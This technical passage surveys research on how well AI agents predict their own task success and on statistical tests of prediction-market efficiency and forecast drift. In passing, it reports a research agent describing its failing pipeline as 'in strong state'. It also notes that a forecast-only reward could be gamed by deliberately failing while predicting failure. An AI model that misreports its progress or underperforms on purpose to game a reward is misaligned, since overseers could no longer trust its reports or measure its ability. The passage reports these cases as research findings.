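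Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary repeated the exercise in *Blind Spots* (autumn 2026) on tasks that an agent carries out by typing terminal commands. They compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model gave five estimates per task after seeing only the task description. The researchers compared the average of these estimates with the results of up to 32 attempts at the task. The table covers TBLite, a set of 100 tasks. The last column shows the score a model would have got by giving its own overall success rate for every task.

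| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Even GLM-5.2 did slightly worse than the constant. That baseline is a little unfair, since nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, but a record of a modest number of past tasks would approximate it well.

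Suvarna and colleagues did not measure discrimination, and their individual examples are mixed. On one task from a harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 gave itself 96% and succeeded 29 times. On another task, both models gave themselves 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

### Forecasts during the task

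Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software repairs, expecting the forecasts to improve as the models gained information. Only four of the ten distinguished the repairs they would complete from those they would fail significantly better at the end than at the first step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, and more slowly on the ones they failed.

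Kaddour and colleagues found a fall in confidence instead. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway through and 17% after three quarters, against a true success rate of 27%. (A predictable fall like this is a flaw in a series of estimates, and there are separate tests for it.) The fall was about as large on successes as on failures, so it did not help to tell them apart. Once the code was finished, a fresh copy of the model reviewed it and estimated a 61% chance of success on average. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the reviewer's average was 73% against a success rate of 35%.

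Halfway forecasts are so weak partly because agents change course. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five models on research questions that required long web searches or expert knowledge. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the final step, but at the halfway point none of the signals they tested, including stated confidence, exceeded 0.60. On one benchmark, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of runs.

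In one of those runs, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it combined the clues and found the right man. The early figures were based on searches that the agent soon abandoned. Li and colleagues found that letting a run finish and restarting it if the final confidence was low worked better than stepping in halfway.

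Their final score is higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured for finished code. Part of the gap is probably because a research agent can often check an answer against every clue in the question, whereas the code had to pass tests that the reviewer could not see. An agent can also become optimistic without checking anything. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning research tasks, describes a run in which the agent called its pipeline "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395.

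### Probes of a model's activations

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tried to predict success without asking the model anything. They ran three small open-weight coding models on Bash, SQL and Python tasks, with at most ten turns per task.

Mammen and colleagues fitted two probes on some tasks and tested them on others. The action probe takes the activations of the model's final layer at the end of each action, averages them over the run, and compresses the result to 64 numbers. It feeds these to a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes. The second probe uses 28 measurements of how far the activations move between one stage of the run and the next.

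In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of the two probes had the highest AUROC, from 0.70 to 0.84. The better probe beat the best method that used only output-token probabilities by 0.03 to 0.14. The results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Bash, where it succeeded 22.5% of the time, are a real counterpart to Model A. Calibration error here is the average gap between forecast and success rate after sorting the forecasts into bands.

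| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-token probability, recalibrated | 0.482 | 0.006 | 0.175 |
| Action probe | 0.650 | 0.042 | 0.167 |
| Movement probe | 0.727 | 0.093 | 0.162 |

The signal with the smallest calibration error sorted the tasks no better than chance, and its Brier score was almost the same as that of a constant 22.5% forecast. Choosing a method by calibration error alone would have meant picking the worst of the three.

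These probes read the whole run, so they can only estimate whether finished work is correct. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports probes that forecast the outcome after each round, using only the history so far. In a simulated web shop, one small model's probe had an AUROC of 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third.

High figures like these may mostly reflect which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two software repairs that the same agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% chance of failure, and every run of the second a 90% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every run of that task the same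 probability.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then applied the distinction to large collections of repeated runs. Predictors that used the early part of a run, including probes of activations, had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing attempts at the same task. In the paper's simulations, stopping runs early was worthwhile only when the AUROC was above roughly 0.84. Knowing which tasks are hard still helps someone decide whether to give an agent a job, but not whether to interrupt an attempt under way.

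### Betting against the model's number

A model's overconfidence can be measured by the profit from betting against it. Suppose a model forecasts an 80% chance of success on each task in a set and succeeds on 55% of them. If someone sells a contract on each task that pays $1 if the model succeeds, priced at the model's forecast, they collect 80 cents and pay out 55 cents on average, for a profit of 25 cents a contract. On TBLite, selling at Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts would have earned 38 cents a contract, and selling at GLM-5.2's would have earned 13 cents.

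Each sale in the first example gains 80 cents or loses 20, so over 100 separate tasks the average profit has a standard error of about 5 cents. An average profit of 25 cents is far too large to be luck. Repeated attempts at one task add less evidence than new tasks do, because their results tend to be the same.

A model's stated probability of success can be tested for efficiency like a market price, using the model's own record as the information. Always selling at that price detects only average overconfidence. A stricter test would be to sell on the kinds of task the model usually fails, buy on the rest, and see whether a profit remains after recalibration.

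In a market, other traders would sell until the price fell to about 55 cents. But nobody trades against an estimate that a model gives in a chat, so it can stay at 80% however many times the model fails. The model also has no money at stake, unlike an AI system that trades on an exchange.

Barkan and colleagues came closest to giving models a stake in their forecasts. They offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each of which earned a simulated $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models could do half the tasks, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average, and perfect choices earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses to accept about half, and its profits rose, mainly because it took fewer bad contracts and not because it got better at ranking tasks by its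 chance of success. All the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities were connected to their decisions.

A model's stated forecast depends on the wording of the question. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy of GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs before giving a number, its forecasts of success fell by 11 to 12 points on both good and bad code. A test that finds overconfidence therefore shows it only for the model and prompt tested.

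### Training on outcomes

Recalibration is the easiest remedy. For GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews, a fitted formula cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-hunting prompt cut it only to 0.30. The formula doesn't change how the tasks are ranked, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

Hathidara's method tries to improve the forecasts themselves. The agent states a confidence c at every step, and once the run ends, training rewards each step with

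1 − (c − Y)².

The reward is 1 minus the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, as in the Brier score, so honest forecasts get the highest average reward. An agent rewarded only for its forecasts could still get a perfect score by failing on purpose and stating a 0% chance of success, so the training also rewards success.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. In each round of training, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. Its success rate stayed near 20%, while its calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version.

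Much of that gain came from a general drop in confidence. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and training lowered the average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the four trained versions scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

Discrimination did improve somewhat. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the most confident tenth of those steps led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. On TextWorld, a set of text games, it did get better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but not over whole runs. A live test in the simulated web shop was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded.

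All of this training used the same kind of tasks as the test. A simple correction can carry over to a similar benchmark. When Suvarna and colleagues moved from TBLite to the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, each model's overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points, so subtracting its overconfidence on TBLite would have removed most of the error on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Models trained to predict their own accuracy find it harder to do so on new kinds of task. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports on models trained to predict their accuracy on some kinds of visual task, such as counting, and then tested on others. The models learned their overall level of accuracy. But when asked which of two new kinds of task they would find harder, they were right 39% to 63% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Training on another model's results taught them as much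 about which kinds were hard as training on their own.

This limit may also apply to larger models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that three frontier models had no detectable advantage over six smaller ones in predicting their own behaviour, including their accuracy. The frontier models' predictions also matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as the frontier models' own. Such forecasts draw on general knowledge of how AI systems perform, which an outside forecaster could also have, and add little private information about the model that made them.

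## Testing prices for bias, profit and inconsistency

Traders should remove predictable errors from a market price by betting against them, a correction that a language model's stated forecast lacks. Researchers test this by comparing prices with outcomes, traders' returns, other forecasts and one another.

### Regressing outcomes on prices

The oldest test fits a straight line through many settled contracts:

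o = a + b × p + error,

where p is the price and o is 1 if the contract paid and 0 if it did not. Efficiency predicts a = 0 and b = 1, which is calibration at every price. Favourite–longshot bias shows up as a negative intercept and a slope above 1.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) ran this regression on Kalshi contracts from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. The sample has 46,282 different contracts on 12,403 events. The paper's figure of over 300,000 contracts counts Yes and No prices separately and includes up to 11 daily prices for the same contract. They fitted the line to Yes prices only, because a No price is a dollar minus the Yes price and adds no information.

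The intercept was −1.74 cents and the slope was 1.034, with a standard error of 0.005. The table shows the win rates that this line implies.

| Yes price | Implied win rate | Average return before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 3.4% | −31% |
| 20 cents | 18.9% | −5% |
| 50 cents | 50.0% | 0% |
| 80 cents | 81.0% | +1% |
| 95 cents | 96.5% | +2% |

The errors are at most about two percentage points, which hardly matters when using the price as a forecast but matters a great deal to someone buying at 5 cents. At 1 cent the line implies a negative win rate, so it can't be right at the lowest prices.

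Bürgi and colleagues could reject a = 0 and b = 1 for every subject, year, trading volume and number of days before closing that they tried. The slope was smaller in the first four months of 2025 (1.021) than in 2024 (1.048), so the bias may be fading. In politics and entertainment, the slope was not significantly different from 1 and the rejection came from the intercept, so Yes was slightly too expensive across most of the price range. For example, Yes contracts priced at 50 cents won about 49% of the time in politics and 48% in entertainment.

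A straight line is a poor fit near 0 and 1, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* uses log odds instead:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where P is the chance that the contract pays. Efficiency again predicts a = 0 and b = 1. If a is near zero, a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The table gives some of the slopes for Kalshi trades up to the end of 2025.

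| Subject | Under 1 hour to settlement | 1–2 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

None of the subjects is AI, and the corrected probability depends on which subject's slope is used. If a contract on the top AI model trades at 70 cents two weeks before settlement, the crypto slope gives a probability of about 72% and the politics slope gives about 82%, ignoring the intercept.

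The differences between subjects are less certain than they appear in the table. Roughly half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is estimation noise when the standard errors account for related contracts. The bias in politics is the most reliable finding, since it also appears on Polymarket, where the average slope is 1.45.

Even that finding seems to conflict with the nearly normal politics slope that Bürgi and colleagues estimated, but the two analyses weight the data differently. The slopes in the table weight each trade by the number of contracts, so large trades dominate, and in politics large trades on Kalshi happened at prices further from the truth. Counting each trade once lowers the politics slope by 0.33 on average. The log-odds analysis also leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95, where about half or more of the Kalshi longshot problem probably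 lies, and it includes trades made months before settlement. Anyone who runs this regression on AI contracts should choose the weighting before looking at the results.

### Returns by price and by side of the trade

A calibration error only matters to traders if they can make money from it. The return on a contract that costs p plus a fee c is

R = (o − p − c) / (p + c).

If prices are efficient, the average return before fees should be zero in every price band. After fees, a trader who pays price p and fee c should lose an average of c / (p + c) of the stake, ignoring interest and any risk premium. During the period studied, takers on Kalshi paid fees at the 0.07 rate and makers paid none. Fees alone should therefore have cost takers at most 6.5% of their stake, or slightly more after rounding.

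Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. Contracts above 50 cents had slightly positive average returns. Takers lost 31.46% on average across all prices and makers lost 9.64%, but makers who bought at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%.

Averages like these can be confusing, because traders as a group neither make nor lose money before fees. Suppose someone buys Yes at 5 cents, someone else buys No at 95, and Yes has a 3% chance. The Yes buyer expects to lose 40% and the No buyer to gain 2.1%, for an average return of −19%, yet the expected loss and gain are both 2 cents. The average return on Kalshi is very negative because it gives small stakes on cheap contracts the same weight as large stakes on expensive ones.

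Bürgi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which traders disagree and slightly overrate unlikely events. In their preferred version, traders on average give a 5% event a 9% chance. Traders with the strongest views accept existing offers instead of waiting for better ones, so takers overpay more than makers do. Disagreement alone doesn't fit the data, because makers would then earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, and they actually lose money on them.

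Risk and small market size may explain why other traders haven't removed the bias. Makers' 2.6% return on higher-priced contracts has a standard deviation of 33%, so a few losses can cancel the gains from many trades. Even in the top tenth of contracts by volume, total trading averaged only $526,245 per contract, and much less is available at any one moment. A large buyer would push the price up and lose part of the 2.6%.

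### The bias on Polymarket, including technology

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) comes closest to testing AI contracts because it reports a separate Tech category. It uses about 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if held to settlement. The table shows average returns with 95% intervals.

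| Sample and weighting | Bought below 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tech, each contract equal | −20.7% (−35.7 to −5.6) | +0.82% (0.46 to 1.17) |
| Tech, each dollar equal | −18.9% (−42.3 to 4.5) | +0.85% (0.23 to 1.46) |
| All subjects, each contract equal | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | +0.28% (0.24 to 0.31) |
| All subjects, each dollar equal | −19.3% (−47.0 to 8.3) | +0.83% (0.60 to 1.07) |
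| All subjects, each event equal | +4.1% (1.3 to 6.9) | +0.39% (0.35 to 0.44) |

High-priced contracts show a gain under every weighting. Low-priced contracts show a loss, but it becomes a gain when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe group related contracts by event and count each event once. Otherwise, an event with many contracts, such as a question with one contract per company, counts many times, and such events tended to have worse returns on their longshots. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did not apply this weighting to individual subjects. Tech had 4,308 traded contracts under only 1,016 events, so counting each event once could shrink its 20.7% loss or turn it into a gain.

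Bettors would find it hard to collect the gain on high-priced Tech contracts. At Polymarket's current Tech rate, the taker fee on a 95-cent contract is 0.25% of the stake, which leaves a gain of about 0.57%. A bank account paying 4% a year earns that much in 52 days, so the strategy beats the bank only on contracts that settle sooner, and only if the quoted price is available for a large enough stake.

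As on Kalshi, longshot buyers lost more when they accepted a seller's offer (31.2%) than when they posted their own (3.5%), with each contract weighted equally. Weighted by dollars, longshot buyers lost 28.7% in the group of contracts with the most previous trading and between 4% and 7% in the other three groups.

### Drawing a sample of AI contracts

Very little of this evidence concerns AI. Bürgi and colleagues have no AI or technology category. Tech accounts for 0.6% of the settled contracts in the Polymarket study, and only some of those are about AI. An analyst who wants results for AI has to build the sample:

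1. **Start from complete records.** Kalshi's data feed gives every trade and identifies its maker and taker. The public dataset that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used has the wording, event and outcome of each Polymarket contract.
2. **Search the wording, not the category.** An AI company's stock market listing may be under finance and an AI law under politics. After a keyword search for labs, models and benchmarks, two people should decide which contracts belong without seeing prices or outcomes.
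3. **Pick price dates that a trader could have known.** Counting back 30 days from the scheduled deadline is safe. Counting back from the actual settlement date isn't, because a contract on a release "by December" settles early only if the release happens.
4. **Keep related contracts together.** The same model may lead a leaderboard for weeks, so ten weekly contracts can amount to little more than one observation.
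5. **Wait for the slow ones.** At the end of the Polymarket study, 9.5% of the money spent on Tech contracts was in contracts that had not settled. Contracts that settle quickly are unlikely to be typical.

The analyst should also record which version of the rules applied and whether each price came from a bid, an ask or a trade. Separate estimates for contracts on leaderboards, release dates and company decisions would be useful, but the samples may be too small. Detecting the bias that the Kalshi line implies at 5 cents takes at least about 500 unrelated contracts at that price.

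### Whether another forecast improves on the price

Prices can be calibrated and still leave out public information. An encompassing test checks for this with a second forecast f, made at the same time as the price:

o − p = w × (f − p) + error.

If the price is efficient with respect to the forecast f, w should be 0, because the gap between the forecast and the price doesn't help predict the price's error. If w is 0.33, the best blend puts one third of the weight on the forecast and two thirds on the price.

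Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test at the hedge fund Bridgewater in *AIA Forecaster*. In their system, several copies of a language model each search the news and estimate a probability. A supervising model examines where their estimates differ, and a formula then moves the result away from 50%. The table compares the system's Brier scores with those of market prices.

| Questions | Market price | AIA Forecaster | Blend | Weight on AIA Forecaster |
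|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from the ForecastBench test set | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| 64 live markets, August 2025 | 0.111 | 0.100 | | |

The AI system's win in the first row is less clear than it looks, because the version that scored 0.075 had the market price in its prompt. Without the price, the system scored 0.085. With only 76 questions, even the larger gap may be luck. Human superforecasters scored 0.074 on the same questions, and their lead over the market was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

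Alur and colleagues do not state when they recorded the prices, so the prices and the forecasts may also reflect information from different times. A gap of a few hours can determine which looks more accurate. They describe a contract on whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. When Elon Musk announced on 27 June that the release would come just after 4 July, the price jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. A system that ran that evening would have beaten that morning's price just by reading the announcement.

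Searches can also leak news from after the cutoff date. Alur and colleagues asked one search tool about a company's shares with a cutoff in July 2024, and it returned a price from July 2025. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained such leaks. Removing the suspicious results barely changed the system's score on ForecastBench, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But with another model, leaks affected 57% of the questions in the heavily traded set.

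On that larger set, a blend of the market and the AI system did better than the market alone, which did better than the system alone. The weight of 0.33 is evidence against market efficiency, because the system's forecasts helped to predict the market's errors. The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, with five dates each, so the interval is too narrow if it treats the questions as independent.

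A positive weight may not mean that the system's forecast contained information missing from the market price. Suppose a program copies the price and then sharpens it with the formula Alur and colleagues use, which turns 80% into 92%. In markets whose prices are too close to 50 cents, as they often are in politics, this program would get a positive weight without using any news. To distinguish new information from bias correction, a tester can use earlier contracts to correct the price for its usual bias before estimating w.

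The live markets are the cleanest comparison because nobody knew the outcomes and the system could not look up the prices. The AI system scored better than the market, but 64 questions are too few to show a reliable difference.

Giving the AI forecast a modest weight leaves little profit. If the price is 60 cents and the AI forecast is 75%, a blend with a weight of w = 0.33 on the AI forecast gives about 65%. A taker buying at 60 cents would expect to gain 5 cents per share and pay 1.2 cents in fees at Polymarket's Tech rate. If the lowest ask were 64 cents, the fee would exceed the expected gain.

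### AI systems trading with their own accounts

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could profit by trading on Kalshi. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each received $10,000 to trade from 12 January to 9 March 2026. They could search the web and make notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their accounts.

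From 9 February the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they lost 1.1% on average. This result is hard to compare with the Kalshi one because the Polymarket period was half as long and the models could search the whole exchange. On Kalshi they chose from 29 fixed series of contracts, including some on AI model rankings.

These losses are weak evidence that Kalshi's prices are efficient. A trader who forecasts as well as the market still pays fees and the bid-ask spread. If those cost 3% each time she reinvests her whole account, she loses about 22% over eight rounds. Zhang and colleagues also value open positions at the current bid, so a position loses value as soon as a model buys it at the ask. The six models traded the same contracts over the same eight weeks, so their results are closer to one experiment than to six.

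One model made 6.02% on Polymarket, but over only three days and with simulated money. Another won 71.4% of the Polymarket contracts it held to settlement. A win rate means little without the prices paid, since someone who buys contracts at 90 cents should win about 90% of them.

### Prices that contradict each other

The tests so far require outcomes, which can take months to arrive. Traders can check related prices against each other immediately, because some combinations of prices are inconsistent whatever happens.

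An event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one. Suppose one contract pays $1 if a lab releases a certain model by June, and another pays $1 if the lab releases it by December. Yes on December costs 30 cents, and someone is bidding 35 cents for Yes on June, so No on June costs 65 cents. A trader can buy Yes on December and No on June for 95 cents, and together they will pay at least $1.

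| Release date | December Yes pays | June No pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| After June, by December | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

She receives at least $1 in every case, so this is an arbitrage, a set of trades that cannot lose money. At the Tech rate, fees take 2.2 cents and leave a certain profit of 2.8 cents. If June is eight months away, she could have earned 2.6 cents in interest on her 97 cents at 4%, so she gains almost nothing by trading unless the release falls between the deadlines. A five-cent inconsistency between prices can therefore last for months even if traders are rational. Prices for different thresholds can be inconsistent in the same way, since a benchmark score above 90% can't be more likely than one above 80%.

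For mutually exclusive outcomes, such as which company has the top model, the prices should add up to $1 if the contracts cover every possibility. The check depends on which way the total misses:

- **The asks add up to less than $1.** Buying every Yes guarantees a profit only if one of the listed companies must win. The LiveBench panel gave 9.5% to a company with no contract on Kalshi, so on that view one Yes on every listed company was worth only about 90 cents.
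- **The bids add up to more than $1.** Buying every No guarantees a profit even if the list is incomplete. With bids of 40, 35 and 30 cents, the three No contracts cost $1.95 and pay $2 if a listed company wins and $3 if none does. Fees reduce the 5-cent profit to 1.6 cents.

In many Polymarket events, traders can avoid tying up that $1.95. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe explain that where exactly one outcome must win, a trader can exchange $1 for one Yes share on each outcome. She can then immediately sell all three for $1.05 and keep the difference, less fees. In such events, prices that add up to much more than $1 should disappear quickly.

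Tests that use the wrong prices can easily find contradictions that don't exist. In an example from Bürgi and colleagues, a Kalshi contract on inflation had Yes on offer at 32 cents and No at 72, for a total of $1.04, while the last trade was at 28 cents. If the last trade in each of several company contracts was at the ask, the prices could add up to well over $1 with no profit available. The test needs bids and asks from the same moment, with enough contracts on offer to make the trade worthwhile. The contracts also need the same rules, since two Arena contracts with different style control settings can both pay.

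Prices can be consistent with each other and still be biased. If three outcomes trade at 5, 5 and 90 cents when their true chances are 3%, 3% and 94%, the prices add up to $1, so there is no arbitrage. But buyers of the 5-cent contracts lose 40% on average. This may be why easier arbitrage has not removed favourite–longshot bias. Where Polymarket lets traders use one dollar for all outcomes, longshot buyers lost 7.8%, compared with 5.9% elsewhere, with each contract weighted equally.

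### When medians do not add up

Pooled forecasts need a looser version of this test, because the medians of consistent forecasts don't always add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their credence among companies A, B and C as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. Each person's credences add up to 100%, but the median for every company is 30%, for a total of 90%. The missing 10 points come from the pooling method.

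The same thing happens with dates. A site might ask when a weak form of AGI will arrive, when a stronger form will arrive, and how many years will separate them. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely.

| Scenario | Weak AGI | Gap | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| 2 | 2030 | 10 years | 2040 |
| 3 | 2035 | 2 years | 2037 |
| Median | 2030 | 2 years | 2037 |

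Her median dates are seven years apart and her median gap is two years. These forecasts are consistent, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Means do add up. Her mean first date, 2031, plus her mean gap of 4⅓ years gives her mean second date, a third of the way through 2035.

Some answers to such questions do contradict each other. If the same people answer both date questions, a median for strong AGI that is earlier than the median for weak AGI is inconsistent. Answers to the gap question also limit the date for strong AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to weak AGI by 2033 and an 80% chance to a gap of at most five years. Each has a 20% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 40%. She must therefore give at least a 60% chance to strong AGI by 2038, and a median of 2045 would contradict her other answers.

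## Testing whether beliefs drift predictably

A forecaster's dates and probabilities can be consistent with each other on any given day and still change in a predictable direction over time. If her forecasts tend to rise again in the month after a rise, she could have forecast better by making the whole change at once. Most tests for this need only the series of forecasts, so researchers can start testing years before the outcome is known.

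### Why a rational forecast has no expected direction

With o as the outcome (0 or 1), let I_t be everything the forecaster knows at time t. Her forecast is the average outcome given that information, f_t = E[o | I_t]. Next month she will know everything she knows now and perhaps something more. The law of iterated expectations says that averaging over the richer information first, and then over what she knows now, gives the same answer as using only what she knows now:

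E[f_{t+1} | I_t] = E[E[o | I_{t+1}] | I_t] = E[o | I_t] = f_t.

A series is a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to a model release this quarter, and tomorrow's news will move her to either 70% or 25%. For her forecasts to be a martingale, the chance of the rise must be one third, because 70 × 1/3 + 25 × 2/3 = 40. If she thinks the rise and the fall are equally likely, she expects to be at 47.5% tomorrow and should say 47.5% today.

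A rational forecast can rise more often than it falls and still have an average change of zero. For example, a rational forecast of 90% ends at 100% nine times in ten, but the fall to zero in the remaining case is nine times as large as the rise.

The simplest test is whether the average revision is zero. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of its own success seem to fail this test. Kaddour and colleagues found that the average estimate fell steadily between the one-quarter and three-quarter points of a run. But nobody knows when a run is a quarter done until it ends, and choosing measurement points in hindsight can create drift even in rational estimates. A cleaner test would compare averages after fixed numbers of steps, counting finished runs as 1 if they succeeded and 0 if they failed.

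Market prices can also drift without anyone making a mistake. Traders give up interest on the money they put into a contract, which can hold its price away from their shared credence. That gap closes as settlement approaches, even without news. A tester can adjust for interest or use only contracts that settle within a few weeks.

### Regressing revisions on earlier revisions

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied the weak form of efficiency to forecasts, taking past forecasts as the information. Let r_t = f_t − f_{t−1} be the latest revision. The regression is

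r_t = a + b × r_{t−1} + error,

and efficiency predicts that a and b are both zero. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 of them showed a positive correlation between revisions. The tests are probably not independent, since oil prices affect the other two subjects, but the direction is very consistent.

A positive b means forecasters respond to news too slowly. Suppose some news should move a forecaster from 40% to 60%, but each month she closes only half of the remaining gap. Her forecasts are 40%, 50%, 55% and 57.5%, so each revision is half the one before and b is 0.5. Anyone who knows this can improve on her forecast by adding b / (1 − b) times her latest revision. After her first move to 50%, that adds 10 points and gives 60%. A negative b means forecasts tend to overshoot and fall back.

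A single question rarely has enough revisions to estimate b. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) proposed pooling revisions across events to make the test more powerful. One model launch can move a dozen AI forecasts on the same day, and the tester should count those revisions as roughly one observation.

The pool also has to include questions on which the event happened. Suppose a breakthrough has a 30% chance of arriving in each of the next three years if it hasn't already arrived. The rational forecast that it arrives within the period is 66% now. If it doesn't arrive, the forecast falls to 51% after one year, 30% after two, and zero after three. The forecasts will seem to drift predictably downward unless the tester includes the cases in which the breakthrough came and the forecast jumped to 100%. A sample of only questions that are still open will therefore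 make rational forecasters look slow to update.

Ordinary significance tests can also mislead, because forecasts near 0 or 100% move less than forecasts near 50%. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, simulated sets of 100 series from a perfectly rational forecaster. A standard correlation test at the 5% level wrongly rejected rationality in 67% of the sets. Standard errors that allow for unequal variance mostly fixed the problem.

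### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin proposed a test based on how much a forecast moves in total. They measure uncertainty by f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%, and they measure movement by adding up the squared changes:

M = Σ (f_{t+1} − f_t)²

R = f_0(1 − f_0) − f_T(1 − f_T).

Here f_0 is the first forecast, f_T is the last, and R is the fall in uncertainty. For a rational forecaster, M and R are equal on average, whatever kind of news arrives. To see why, subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement over a single step. The squares of f_{t+1} cancel, leaving

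(2f_t − 1) × (f_t − f_{t+1}).

The forecaster already knows the value of the first bracket, and the second averages zero for a martingale, so their product also averages zero. Excess movement, M − R, is positive when forecasts tend to drift back towards 50% and negative when they tend to drift away from it.

The table shows two invented paths that both start at 50% and end in certainty.

| Forecasts | Squared changes | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
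|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 0 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.81 | 1.31 | 0.25 |

The calmer path moved less than expected and the wilder one far more, but a rational forecaster could have produced either. More than half of the wilder path's movement came from the last step, when an event with a 90% chance did not happen, which should occur one time in ten.

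An example from Augenblick and Rabin shows that the equality holds only on average. Someone watches two fair coin tosses and forecasts the probability that both will be heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is heads, she goes to 50% and then to 0 or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. If it is tails, she goes to zero, for a movement of 0.0625. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is the 0.1875 that the formula gives, although neither case produces exactly that amount.

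Jumps in response to real news can look just as irrational. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the professional Go player Fan Hui, Metaculus's forecast that a program would beat a professional went from 30% to 90%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The movement was 0.36, but uncertainty fell by only 0.12. Rational forecasters at 30% can make that jump up to a third of the time, so it is almost no evidence about whether these forecasters were rational.

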